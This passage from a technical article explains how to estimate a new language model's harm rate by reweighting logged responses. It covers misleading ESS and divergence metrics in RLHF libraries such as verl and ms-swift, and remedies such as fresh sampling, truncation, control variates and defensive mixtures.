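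RLHF training systems estimate the divergence in the opposite direction to Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample-size rule. The direction makes little difference when the model has drifted slightly everywhere, but it can matter a lot when the sampling policy almost never produces some of the target policy's output. For the numbered plans, which the new model writes in 30% of replies and the old one in 0.01%, the rule's divergence is 2.15 and the trainer's is 0.36. Averaged per token over 400-token replies, the trainer's figure falls to 0.0009, which looks like almost perfect agreement between the two models.

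A per-token KL that looks small can still be too large for reweighting whole responses. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) includes a sample health check that warns when the per-token KL exceeds 0.1. If the log-ratios are independent and normal, a KL of 0.1 per token gives 50-token responses an ESS of 0.0045% of n. KL measured on a stale sampler's own text also failed to detect training collapses that Li and colleagues report.

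### How verl processes the weights

verl is a widely used open-source library for this kind of training. The order of its calculations matters, and the code, verl's *Rollout Correction Helper Module* (2025), settles it:

1. verl subtracts the log-probability that the sampler recorded for each token from the trainer's log-probability for the same token.
2. In token mode, it exponentiates each difference to get a separate weight for each token. In sequence mode, it adds up the differences first, and every token in a response gets the same weight.
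3. Before exponentiating, it limits the logarithm to between −20 and 20, so no weight can exceed about 485 million. This safety bound prevents numerical overflow.
4. It reduces every weight above 2.0 to 2.0. Developers can choose another cap, or a range outside which the weight becomes zero.
5. It logs the average, standard deviation and ESS of the resulting weights.
6. If the developer asks for it, verl rescales these weights to average 1.
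7. It can also reject tokens or whole responses with extreme ratios, which removes them from the update.
8. It logs the KL estimates and the chi-squared divergence from the uncapped ratios, for all responses, including rejected ones.

The ESS is therefore computed after the cap and before rejection. It is an average over tokens, even in sequence mode, so a response of 1,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 100.

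Li's guide differs from the verl code in places. Li describes the largest token weight in the log as the value before the cap, but verl records it after the cap, so it can't exceed 2.0 at the default setting. Li also gives 0.6 and 1.4 as example rejection limits for token ratios, but the code applies these limits to the inverse of each ratio, so it keeps ratios between 0.71 and 1.67.

### What the cap does to the ESS

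Suppose a batch has 100 responses, 99 with a sequence weight of 0.5 and one with a weight of 50.5. The weights sum to 100, so their average is exactly 1. The sum of their squares is 2,575, and the ESS is 10,000/2,575, or 3.9. Capping the large weight at 2 reduces the sum to 51.5 and the sum of squares to 28.75:

$$\frac{51.5^2}{28.75}\approx 92.$$

Capping the weights raises the ESS from 3.9% to 92% without any new data. If the heavy response is the only harmful one, the self-normalised harm rate falls from 50.5% to 3.9%. The 92% figure is reasonable to log during training, because the update uses the capped weights and no response dominates it. But an evaluator needs the target policy's harm rate, and the capped weights give a precise estimate of a different quantity.

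Li's health check would pass this batch if the responses were of ordinary length and had no extreme token ratios. It warns when the average weight is below 0.5 or above 2, the weights' standard deviation is above 1, the ESS is below 30%, or the token-level KL or chi-squared is too high. The capped weights in this batch average 0.515, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

With the default cap, two of those warnings can never appear, because weights between 0 and 2 can't average more than 2 or have a standard deviation above 1. The warning for an ESS below 30% can still appear, but only if the average weight has fallen below 0.6. No squared weight can exceed twice the weight itself, so the ESS fraction is always at least half the average.

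The problem is visible in one logged metric, `chi2_seq`, the sequence-level chi-squared that verl computes from uncapped products of token ratios. In this batch it is 25.75 − 1 = 24.75. When the average weight is 1, the raw ESS fraction is 1/(1 + `chi2_seq`), which here is 3.9%. The sample health check uses only the token-level chi-squared.

### ESS over tokens and ESS over responses

Even without a cap, the ESS can be far too high if the software computes it over tokens rather than whole responses. When token ratios are independent and equally variable, the expected ESS fraction for whole responses of T tokens is the token-level fraction raised to the power T. For 500-token responses, a token-level ESS of 99% corresponds to a response-level ESS of about 0.7% (0.99^500).

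The next table uses the model from the earlier ESS calculations, in which token log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1. The figures are for very large batches.

| Tokens per response | ESS over tokens | ESS over responses, uncapped | ESS over responses, capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.67% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.0045% | 12% |

At 500 tokens, the capped figure is just below the 30% warning level, although the true figure is about 40 times lower. In token mode, the log would show 99% for all three lengths.

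Each token weight corrects for the probability of its own token but not for that of the preceding text, which still occurs as often as it does under the sampling policy. Li bounds the resulting bias by a term that grows with the square of the response's length. This bias can be acceptable for a training update when the two models are close. However, token weights don't give the target's harm rate, because a judge labels whole responses, which need sequence weights.

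### The same names in another library

Swift's *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, which documents the training library ms-swift, also defines a sequence-level weight, an ESS and a metric called chi2_seq. Its sequence-level weight is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$w_{\text{Swift}}=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^{1/T}.$$

The geometric mean of the per-token ratios is useful in training because it removes the effect of response length. A fixed limit on the product of the ratios rejects long responses much more often than short ones, even when the models agree equally well on each token. Li calls this the length trap and warns that a model trained this way would learn mostly from short answers. An evaluator, however, needs the weight to include the effect of length.

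If each of the 100 responses in the earlier example has 500 tokens, with its ratio spread evenly over them, the geometric mean is 0.9986 for each of the 99 light responses and 1.008 for the heavy one.

| Reading | Value for the same 100 responses |
|---|---|
| ESS of the raw sequence weights | 3.9% |
| verl, ESS in sequence mode | 92% |
| verl, ESS in token mode | nearly 100% |
| Swift, ESS in sequence mode | nearly 100% |
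| verl, chi2_seq | 24.75 |
| Swift, chi2_seq | −0.003 |

Swift uses the standard ESS formula, but it's unclear from the documentation whether it caps the weights in the formula. A cap would make no difference in this batch because both geometric means are far below the default cap of 2.

Neither verl nor Swift lists Pareto k-hat among its metrics, and an evaluator couldn't recover it from capped weights. Ordered Policy Optimization comes closer, but it imposes a Pareto tail profile on the training ratios instead of measuring their existing tail, so a fit to the adjusted ratios would partly reflect the imposed profile. Its tests are on MuJoCo, a physics simulator used for robot control, and on Atari games, so they don't show how the method would work on language models.

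### Training methods that act on the ESS

Four recent methods use the ESS to control training, and they differ in which ratios they measure.

Huang and colleagues, who saw the ESS fall before accuracy collapsed, use it to set the learning rate, which determines the size of each update:

$$\eta_{\text{used}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{ESS}/n}{\text{ESS}/n\ \text{with fresh responses}}}.$$

If the ESS falls to a quarter of the value it has with fresh responses, the learning rate halves. The ESS calculation uses uncapped sequence weights, even though the update caps those weights at 8. Earlier tests also tried caps and rejection rules with limits of 2 and 8, applied to token ratios, products and geometric means. Some delayed the collapse, but none reliably prevented it.

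With responses up to ten updates old, the full method reached 71.6% on a set of 500 maths problems, against 72.0% for training on fresh responses, and used 31% fewer GPU-hours. It remained stable with responses up to 128 updates old. Not all of this is due to the ESS, because the method also includes a new way of reducing the variance of the update. But in separate tests of each part, the learning-rate rule improved stability and accuracy by itself. A fixed learning rate ten times lower also made the run more stable, but learning was slower and final accuracy was lower.

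Their reference value is the ESS computed with fresh responses. This is in effect an identity test, so it should be 100%. It was 100% in the maths runs but only 55% in the tool-use runs, where responses could be up to 12,288 tokens long. If the log-weights were normally distributed, an ESS of 55% would mean a standard deviation of about 0.77, so each weight would typically be off by more than a factor of 2. The training rule divides this loss out, but an evaluator would have to fix it.

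Fakoor and colleagues compute the ESS over tokens and use it in place of PPO's fixed clip range. If the ESS is 90%, they cap token weights at 0.9 and add a penalty of strength 0.1 to the training objective for moving away from the sampling policy. When all the ratios are 1, the ESS is 100%, so the cap is 1 and the penalty disappears.

The new method's clearest success was in training an 8-billion-parameter model on responses generated at 8-bit precision. Both it and GRPO peaked at step 16 with nearly the same reward, but GRPO fell below its starting reward by step 22, while the new method was still close to its peak at step 35. Other results were mixed. In a separate comparison on a smaller model, with longer answers allowed, GRPO with the widest of three clip ranges did better on all five benchmarks. Each configuration had only one run, so small differences mean little.

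Their temperature experiment shows that ESS can fail to reflect a change in the sampling policy. They generated responses at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 but left the temperature out of both the recorded log-probabilities and the trainer's. At 0.6, training collapsed with both methods. They don't treat a high ESS as a guarantee that the two policies are close.

Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, choose the ESS in advance and change the weights until they reach it. They replace each sequence weight w with

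$$w^{\alpha},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1,$$

and use the largest α that meets the target within the group of responses to each prompt. An α of 1 leaves the weights alone, and an α of 0 makes them all equal.

Nine of the ten logged responses have a weight of 0.2 and one has a weight of 8.2, so the heavy response counts 41 times as much as each of the others. If the target ESS is 5, an α of about 0.48 reaches it by reducing that ratio to 6, since (9 + 6)²/(9 + 36) = 5. If only the heavy response is harmful, the estimated harm rate drops from 82% to 40%.

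The 40% is an estimate for a different model. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues prove that the tempered weights are the correct importance weights for a policy part-way between the sampling policy and the target, apart from a constant for each prompt. This can be worthwhile in training, because moving towards the sampling policy makes the update steadier. With responses 32 updates old, the method averaged 44.4% over five maths benchmarks and three runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, against 42.3% for the best of four alternatives. On a 3-billion-parameter model the figures were 18.5% and 16.2%. But an evaluator can't use the resulting ESS as a check, because the method reaches its ESS target whatever the original weights were.

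Li and colleagues use the ESS to decide when to update the sampler's copy of the model. They calculate it from token ratios that exclude differences between the two programs, and when the ESS falls below one half, they copy the trainer's current weights to the sampler.

On a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to build arithmetic expressions, ordinary importance weighting kept training close to a run with fresh responses until step 11, when the ESS crossed that limit. With the copying rule and the other corrections, the trained model's KL from a fresh-response run stayed within about twice the normal KL between two such runs. But staying close in KL didn't guarantee accuracy. After 40 steps, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 31.7% of test problems with the full method, 32.0% with the best existing correction, and 46.5% when trained on fresh responses.

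An ESS limit of 50% is far too lenient for evaluating whole responses, because it applies to individual tokens. If token ratios were independent, a token-level ESS of 50% would mean an ESS of about 0.1% for ten-token responses.

### Which readings an evaluator can reuse

The metrics in a training log compare the model at a given training step with the sampler at that step. They apply to an evaluation only if that model is the evaluation's target policy and that sampler is its sampling policy. Even then, several need to be recomputed.

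| Reading | Use in an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Clip fraction | None, since it ignores both the size of large ratios and the length of responses |
| ESS from capped weights or over tokens | Recompute from raw sequence weights |
| Average weight in verl | Recompute, because it comes after the cap |
| Largest weight in verl, sequence mode | Reuse, since only the safety bound limits it |
| chi2_seq in verl | Reuse, together with the raw average weight |
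| chi2_seq in Swift | Recompute, because it uses geometric means |
| Direct and k3 estimates of KL in verl | Reuse their difference to check the average token ratio |
| ESS from Huang and colleagues' method | Reuse, since it comes from uncapped sequence weights |

The chi2_seq figure in verl can reveal missing responses when the ESS doesn't. In most samples of the numbered-plans example, every weight is 0.70 and the ESS is 100%. The average squared weight is 0.49, so chi2_seq is −0.51. A true chi-squared divergence can't be negative, so a negative value means the batch's average weight is below 1, either by chance or because something is wrong.

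The two KL estimates provide a similar check on tokens. Subtracting the direct estimate from k3 cancels the logarithms and leaves the average token ratio minus 1. verl computes both from uncapped ratios, so the cap doesn't affect the result. If the direct estimate is 0.004 and k3 is 0.001, the average ratio is 0.997. If the expected ratio at each token really were 0.997, this small shortfall would compound over 500 tokens to give an expected sequence weight of 0.22 instead of 1.

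The most useful parts of a training log are the stored tokens and the log-probabilities the sampler recorded for them. Li notes that developers must switch on the recording of log-probabilities. An evaluator can score the stored tokens under the target policy and run all the earlier checks on the uncapped sequence weights.

The stored batch also has to include the responses that training discarded. Some systems drop every prompt on which all the responses earned the same reward, because those prompts contribute nothing to the update. In one run by Fakoor and colleagues, this filter kept 240 of 1,152 responses at the last logged step. If the reward were a harm label, the filter would remove every prompt on which all the responses were harmless, and the harm rate among the remaining responses could be several times too high.

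## What to do when a check fails

If the identity test fails, the evaluator has to fix the scoring first, because every remedy except fresh sampling still depends on the likelihoods. For other failures, it makes sense to consider the remedies in this order:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sampling | Wrong likelihoods, uneven weights, missing outputs | New labels |
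| Truncation | A few very large weights | Bias, usually towards less harm |
| Control variates and doubly robust estimates | Noise from uneven weights | For doubly robust estimates, an outcome model and new text from the target |
| A different sampling policy | Large weights, missing outputs | New outputs and labels |
| A narrower question | Weights too uneven for the original question | No answer to the original question |

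### Fresh sampling

Fresh sampling removes the weights, so it is the best choice whenever the evaluator can run the target and has the budget to label its outputs. Its precision is also predictable, because a harm label has a variance of at most 0.25. With 400 independent fresh labels, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points for any target.

To compare budgets, the evaluator needs the variance that each labelled output contributes:

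$$v_{\text{fresh}}=\mu(1-\mu),\qquad v_{\text{weighted}}=\mathbb{E}_q[w^2f]-\mu^2,\qquad \text{labels needed}=\frac{v}{(\text{standard error})^2}.$$

Multiplying the number of labels by the cost of producing and labelling one output gives the budget. For two of the earlier examples, the unnormalised estimate compares with fresh sampling as follows:

| Target's harm rate | Source of outputs | Variance per labelled output | Labels for a 10% relative error |
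|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Target | 0.0099 | 9,900 |
| 1% | Log with a harm rate of 0.05% | 0.2 | 200,000 |
| 0.01% | Target | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| 0.01% | Proposal that is harmful half the time | 0.00000001 | 100 |

Labels already in a log cost nothing more, but they may not be worth much. In the first example, 500 fresh labels at a dollar each would give the same precision as the log's 10,000 labels, without requiring likelihoods or overlap.

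The log is a poor source for the weighted variance, because the variance computed from it leaves out any large weights the log is missing. A few unlabelled responses from the target are more informative. The average squared weight under the sampling policy equals the average weight over the target's own responses, and the inverse of that average is the true ESS as a fraction of n. In the numbered-plans example, about 30 of 100 fresh replies from the target would contain a plan and have a weight of 3,000. The average weight would be around 900, which implies an ESS of about 0.1% of n, whereas the ESS computed from most logs of 1,000 replies is 100% of n.

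A cheap judge can reduce the cost of fresh sampling. The evaluator uses the judge to score n fresh responses, pays for trusted labels on a random m of them, and computes

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f(s_i)+\frac1m\sum_{\text{labelled}}\big(f_i-\hat f(s_i)\big),$$

where f̂(s) is the trusted label predicted from the judge's score s. The second sum corrects the judge's average error on this target. If a trusted label costs c times as much as a judged response, the best ratio of m to n is roughly the square root of the prediction errors' variance divided by c times the variance of the predictions. With equal variances and a cost ratio of 16, the evaluator should label about one response in four.

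Landesberg and Narayan cut labelling costs by learning a correction to the cheap judge's scores once, from the logged model's responses, and reusing it for the other policies. Labelling all 25,000 responses with GPT-5 would have cost $55. Scoring them with the cheap judge and buying 250 GPT-5 labels cost $4.05, and the resulting estimates ranked 99% of the pairs of policies correctly. A correction learned on one policy may not suit another, so they recommend testing it on 50 to 200 trusted labels from each target policy, which costs 11 to 44 cents at their prices. The correction failed this test on the policy told to mislead users, which the corrected judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

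Fresh sampling is impossible when only deployment produces the outcome, as with real users' satisfaction or patients' survival, and it requires too many labels when harms are very rare. With 10,000 labels, the relative error is 20% or less only if the harm rate is at least about 0.25%, which gives about 25 harmful responses. Reweighting can estimate much rarer harms, but Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights to build its proposals, so outsiders can't use it to test a closed model.

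### Truncation

Truncation replaces every weight above a limit τ with τ. *Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) recommends a limit of √n, or 100 for a log of 10,000 responses. As the log grows, this limit rises fast enough for the bias to vanish but slowly enough for the variance to vanish too. A fixed limit leaves a bias that more data doesn't remove. *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking* (London, Buchholz and colleagues, 2023) tested limits of 10, 20 and 50 on simulated lists of recommended items, and the error stopped falling even as more data was added.

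The bias of the truncated, unnormalised estimate is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\max(w-\tau,\,0)\,f\big].$$

For a harm rate, this bias can only be negative or zero. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018), which caps the product of weight and outcome, gives the extreme example of a limit of zero, which makes every estimate zero. If the estimate is self-normalised, the bias can be positive or negative. Suppose the heavy response among the ten is harmless and the other nine are harmful. A limit of √10, or about 3.2, then raises the self-normalised harm rate from 18% to 36%.

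In the earlier log of 1,000 responses, insults have a weight of 1 and threats a weight of 100. The target's harm rate is 4%, half of it from threats. Truncating the weights at √1,000, or about 32, reduces the root mean square error, the usual standard, from 4.5 to 2.0 percentage points, but it also lowers the average estimate from 4% to 2.6%. Truncation doesn't help the 82% of logs that contain no threats, because they have no large weights to cap.

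Ionides expects truncation to cause little bias because, with a reasonable sampling distribution, samples with extreme weights should usually have small outcomes. That is a poor assumption for a new model's harms. A harmful response gets a large weight when the new model writes it far more often than the old one did, which is the kind of change a safety evaluation is meant to find.

The best limit is higher when the weights have heavier tails, which Ionides calls slightly strange. When k is above 0.5, the best limit grows in proportion to n^k because bias matters more than variance. Ignoring the unknown constant, a log of 10,000 responses with a k of 0.7 would need a limit of about 630 instead of 100. Ionides also shows how to choose the limit from the data by minimising an estimate of squared bias plus variance. The bias is estimated from the weight that truncation removes, so the estimate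 is zero when the heavily weighted responses were never sampled.

Vehtari and colleagues truncate weights at √n times the average weight. Scaling by the average is necessary when the weights are known only up to a constant, but one enormous weight can then raise the limit so far that other large weights are not truncated. An evaluator with properly normalised likelihoods can avoid this by using √n alone. In Vehtari and colleagues' simulations, truncation was often too severe, and its standard errors were too small when k was above 0.5. Like truncation, Pareto smoothing changes the largest weights without regard to whether the responses are harmful.

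Truncation is still useful for showing that a model is dangerous. The expected value of the truncated, unnormalised estimate can't exceed the true harm rate, so a valid lower confidence limit for that value is also valid for the harm rate. This limit can show that the rate is at least 2%, for example, but not that it is at most 2%.

### Control variates

A control variate reduces noise by using a quantity with a known expected value. The average weight w̄ is a natural choice because its expected value is 1:

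$$\hat\mu_\beta=\frac1n\sum_i w_if_i+\beta\,(1-\bar w).$$

The estimate is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary unnormalised estimate, which counts any missing weight as harmless, while setting it to 1 counts that weight as harmful.

Both versions take almost no extra computation, and the gap between them shows how much the missing weight could matter. In most numbered-plans logs they give 0% and 30%, and the true rate can be anywhere in that range. In a typical log without threats they give 2% and 4%, and the true rate is 4%. These figures aren't formal bounds, because the average weight also varies by chance. The two figures also hardly differ if the missing harm is as rare as the buffoon.

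Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study the value of β that minimises the variance:

$$\beta^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,\,wf)}{\operatorname{Var}(w)}.$$

In large samples, self-normalising is equivalent to setting β to the true mean μ, which is usually not the best value. Jeunen and Gupta prove that with bounded weights and enough data, the estimate using the best β is at least as accurate as the self-normalised estimate.

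But the evaluator has to estimate β* from the log. In the log of insults and threats, one threat among 1,000 responses raises the unnormalised estimate to about 12%, and the control variate brings it back to 4.0%. If the log contains no threats, the estimated β* is about 49 and the estimated harm rate is 100%. Real weights vary for many reasons besides harm, so the control variate usually wouldn't succeed or fail this dramatically. Estimating β* on one part of the log and applying it to another removes the bias from using the same data twice, but it doesn't correct for the absence of threats in the log.

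### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimate replaces the single number β with a model that predicts the outcome of each response:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat g(x_i)+w_i\big(f_i-\hat m(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here m̂ is the predicted outcome of the logged response y to prompt x, and ĝ is the average prediction over the target's own responses to that prompt. The weights now multiply prediction errors instead of whole outcomes. If those errors are small, so is the noise. Write ŵ for the computed weights and w for the correct ones. For a predictor trained on separate data, the bias is

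$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(\hat w-w)(f-\hat m)\big].$$

The doubly robust estimate has zero bias if either the weights or the predictions are correct. But this protection is weakest when overlap is poor. The largest weights belong to responses that the sampling policy rarely produces, so the log contains few or no examples of them for training the predictor. In the numbered-plans example, the predictor has no harmful plans in its training data and may predict no harm. The log also contains no plans whose labels could reveal the mistake. If the predictor does predict no harm, the estimate is 0% with a standard error of zero, even if every plan is harmful.

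Computing ĝ usually requires new text from the target. An evaluator who can generate that text can often label some of it too, which removes the need for weights. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, the best doubly robust estimates ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for fresh responses with a corrected judge. Doubly robust estimation is more useful when the target can produce text but the outcome can be observed only in deployment, provided the log has good overlap.

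### Changing the sampling policy

An evaluator who can collect new outputs can include the target in the sampling policy. For each response, the evaluator uses the target with probability a and the original sampling policy otherwise, then computes the weight from the mixture:

$$w(y)=\frac{p(y)}{a\,p(y)+(1-a)\,q(y)}\le\frac1a.$$

*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) introduced this safeguard, which requires both models to score every response, whichever model wrote it. With a at 0.1, no weight exceeds 10, the true ESS is at least 10% of n, and the average squared weighted label is at most ten times its value under plain sampling. If the original proposal produced harmful responses half the time, the mixture still does so about 45% of the time, so the safeguard gives up few harmful samples.

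The choice between models has to happen once per response. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities at every token, which limits each token ratio to 1/a but the sequence weight only to

$$\Big(\frac1a\Big)^T.$$

With a at 0.5 and 300 tokens, the upper limit on the importance weight is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for token-level mixing, compared with 2 for mixing once per response. Mixing once guarantees that a share a of responses come entirely from the target, which token-level mixing does not. Angell and colleagues note that token-level mixing keeps the KL divergence of the target from the proposal finite, but a finite divergence can still be far too large for a reliable estimate from any practical sample.

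They also let the unsafe model write only the first part of a response before the target takes over. The later token ratios are all 1, so only the opening affects the weight. In the earlier token model, switching after 100 tokens raises the ESS of a 500-token response from 0.67% to 37%. But the target may turn a harmful opening into a refusal, which reduces the number of harmful responses.

A sample can miss some kinds of harm even when the weights are limited. If the target produces "buffoon" once in 100,000 responses and the unsafe variant never does, a mixture with a = 0.1 produces it once in a million responses on average. Finding this harm requires a different proposal.

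Several proposals can cover more kinds of harm than one. If n_j of the n responses come from proposal q_j, the denominator should be their combined probability:

$$w(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\sum_j (n_j/n)\,q_j(y)}.$$

Suppose one unsafe variant says "numbskull" half the time and almost never says "buffoon", while another does the reverse. With equal numbers of responses from each, the combined formula gives the correct insult rate of 11 in a million. Dividing each response's probability only by its probability under the variant that produced it gives, in nearly every run, 1 in a million for the first variant and 10 in a million for the second. These average 5.5 in a million, half the true rate. The combined formula requires computing each response's probability under every proposal. Angell and colleagues draw responses from a random collection of proposals when choosing one, but use only the chosen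 proposal for the final estimates.

For logged data, the equivalent is to send a small share of real conversations to the target, if it is safe enough for a limited release. When 5% of conversations go to the target, no weight in the new log exceeds 20. Those conversations are also a fresh sample that includes outcomes only deployment can produce.

Bridging replaces one large change of distribution with several small ones. To estimate a rare harm, the evaluator can start with harmful responses from an unsafe variant and reweight them towards a slightly safer policy. The evaluator then resamples them in proportion to their weights and makes random edits that preserve the new policy's distribution of harmful responses. The evaluator repeats this until reaching the target policy, then multiplies the first variant's harm rate by the average weight from every step.

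Tempered weights, which some training systems use, can define the intermediate policies. In the 1,000-token example, the log-weights have a variance of 10 and the ESS is 0.0045%. Using five equal steps reduces the variance at each step to 10/25, or 0.4, and raises the ESS at each step to about 67%. The edits require many more calls to the models and the judge. Errors also accumulate across the steps, and a kind of harm absent at the start may never appear.

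### Narrowing the question

If none of these remedies is practical, the evaluator may be able to answer a narrower question. If the outcome, such as whether the model starts by refusing, depends only on the first 100 tokens, the weight needs only those 100 ratios. For a 1,000-token response in the token model, this raises the ESS from 0.0045% to 37%. The judge must see only those 100 tokens, and the result doesn't measure harm that appears later.

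A policy closer to the one that produced the log is also easier to evaluate, such as an earlier version of the new model or the old model with a smaller change to its prompt. But mixing the old and new models at random doesn't make the new one easier to evaluate. If 5% of users get the new model, the overall harm rate is 95% of the old model's rate plus 5% of the new model's. The estimate of the overall rate is more precise because the new model's share is small, but calculating the new model's rate from it multiplies the error by 20.

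Ranking policies can be easier than estimating their levels if the estimates share the same error. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, the corrected judge overrated the unhelpful policy but still ranked it last, so they advise reporting only the ranking when the judge fails their test. But a judge that favours one policy's style can reverse a ranking, and unreliable weights make the ranking unreliable too. If two targets give similar weights to the same responses, the evaluator should estimate their difference directly from (w_A − w_B)f, because much of the noise cancels.

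### Testing a repair

As with stabilised and capped weights, any diagnostic computed after a repair describes the repaired weights, so the evaluator should report the ESS, k-hat and the estimate for both the raw and the repaired weights. If the evaluator instead changes the sampling policy, the new weights are true probability ratios for new data, so an improvement in the diagnostics can be real. The checks can still miss outputs that no sampling policy produced.

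The best way to test a repair is to use it on a policy whose harm rate is already known from fresh sampling. The test policy should be about as far from the log as the real target is, so a copy of the logged model is too easy. Its harm rate should also differ clearly from the log's, because a method that pulls every estimate towards the log's average will look accurate on any policy near that average. If the real target's outcomes come only from deployment, a past release with known results can serve as the test. For a rare harm, the evaluator can use a milder version that plain sampling can measure. The evaluator should fix the truncation limit and other settings before seeing the test result, or keep a second test policy to check the final settings.

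### What to disclose

A report of a weighted estimate should include:

- The exact target and sampling policies, with their prompts, templates and decoding settings, and whether the sampling policy used top-p or top-k.
- How the evaluator obtained the likelihoods, and the result of the identity test.
- The numbers of prompts and responses, and how many the evaluator dropped and why.
- The judge, the threshold for harm, and any check of the judge on the target's own responses.
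- The formula for the estimate, including whether it is self-normalised.
- The average raw weight with its standard error, the raw ESS over whole responses, the largest weight and its share of the total, and k-hat with the sample size.
- For a harm rate, the number of harmful responses, n_f, and the largest share of the estimate that comes from one response.
- Every change to the weights, how many responses it affected, and the estimate before and after it.
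- The method for the confidence interval, and whether it treats responses to the same prompt as independent.
- The results of any fresh sampling or test on a policy with a known answer, including tests that failed.
- The kinds of harm that each sampling policy produced, and any known kinds that it did not.
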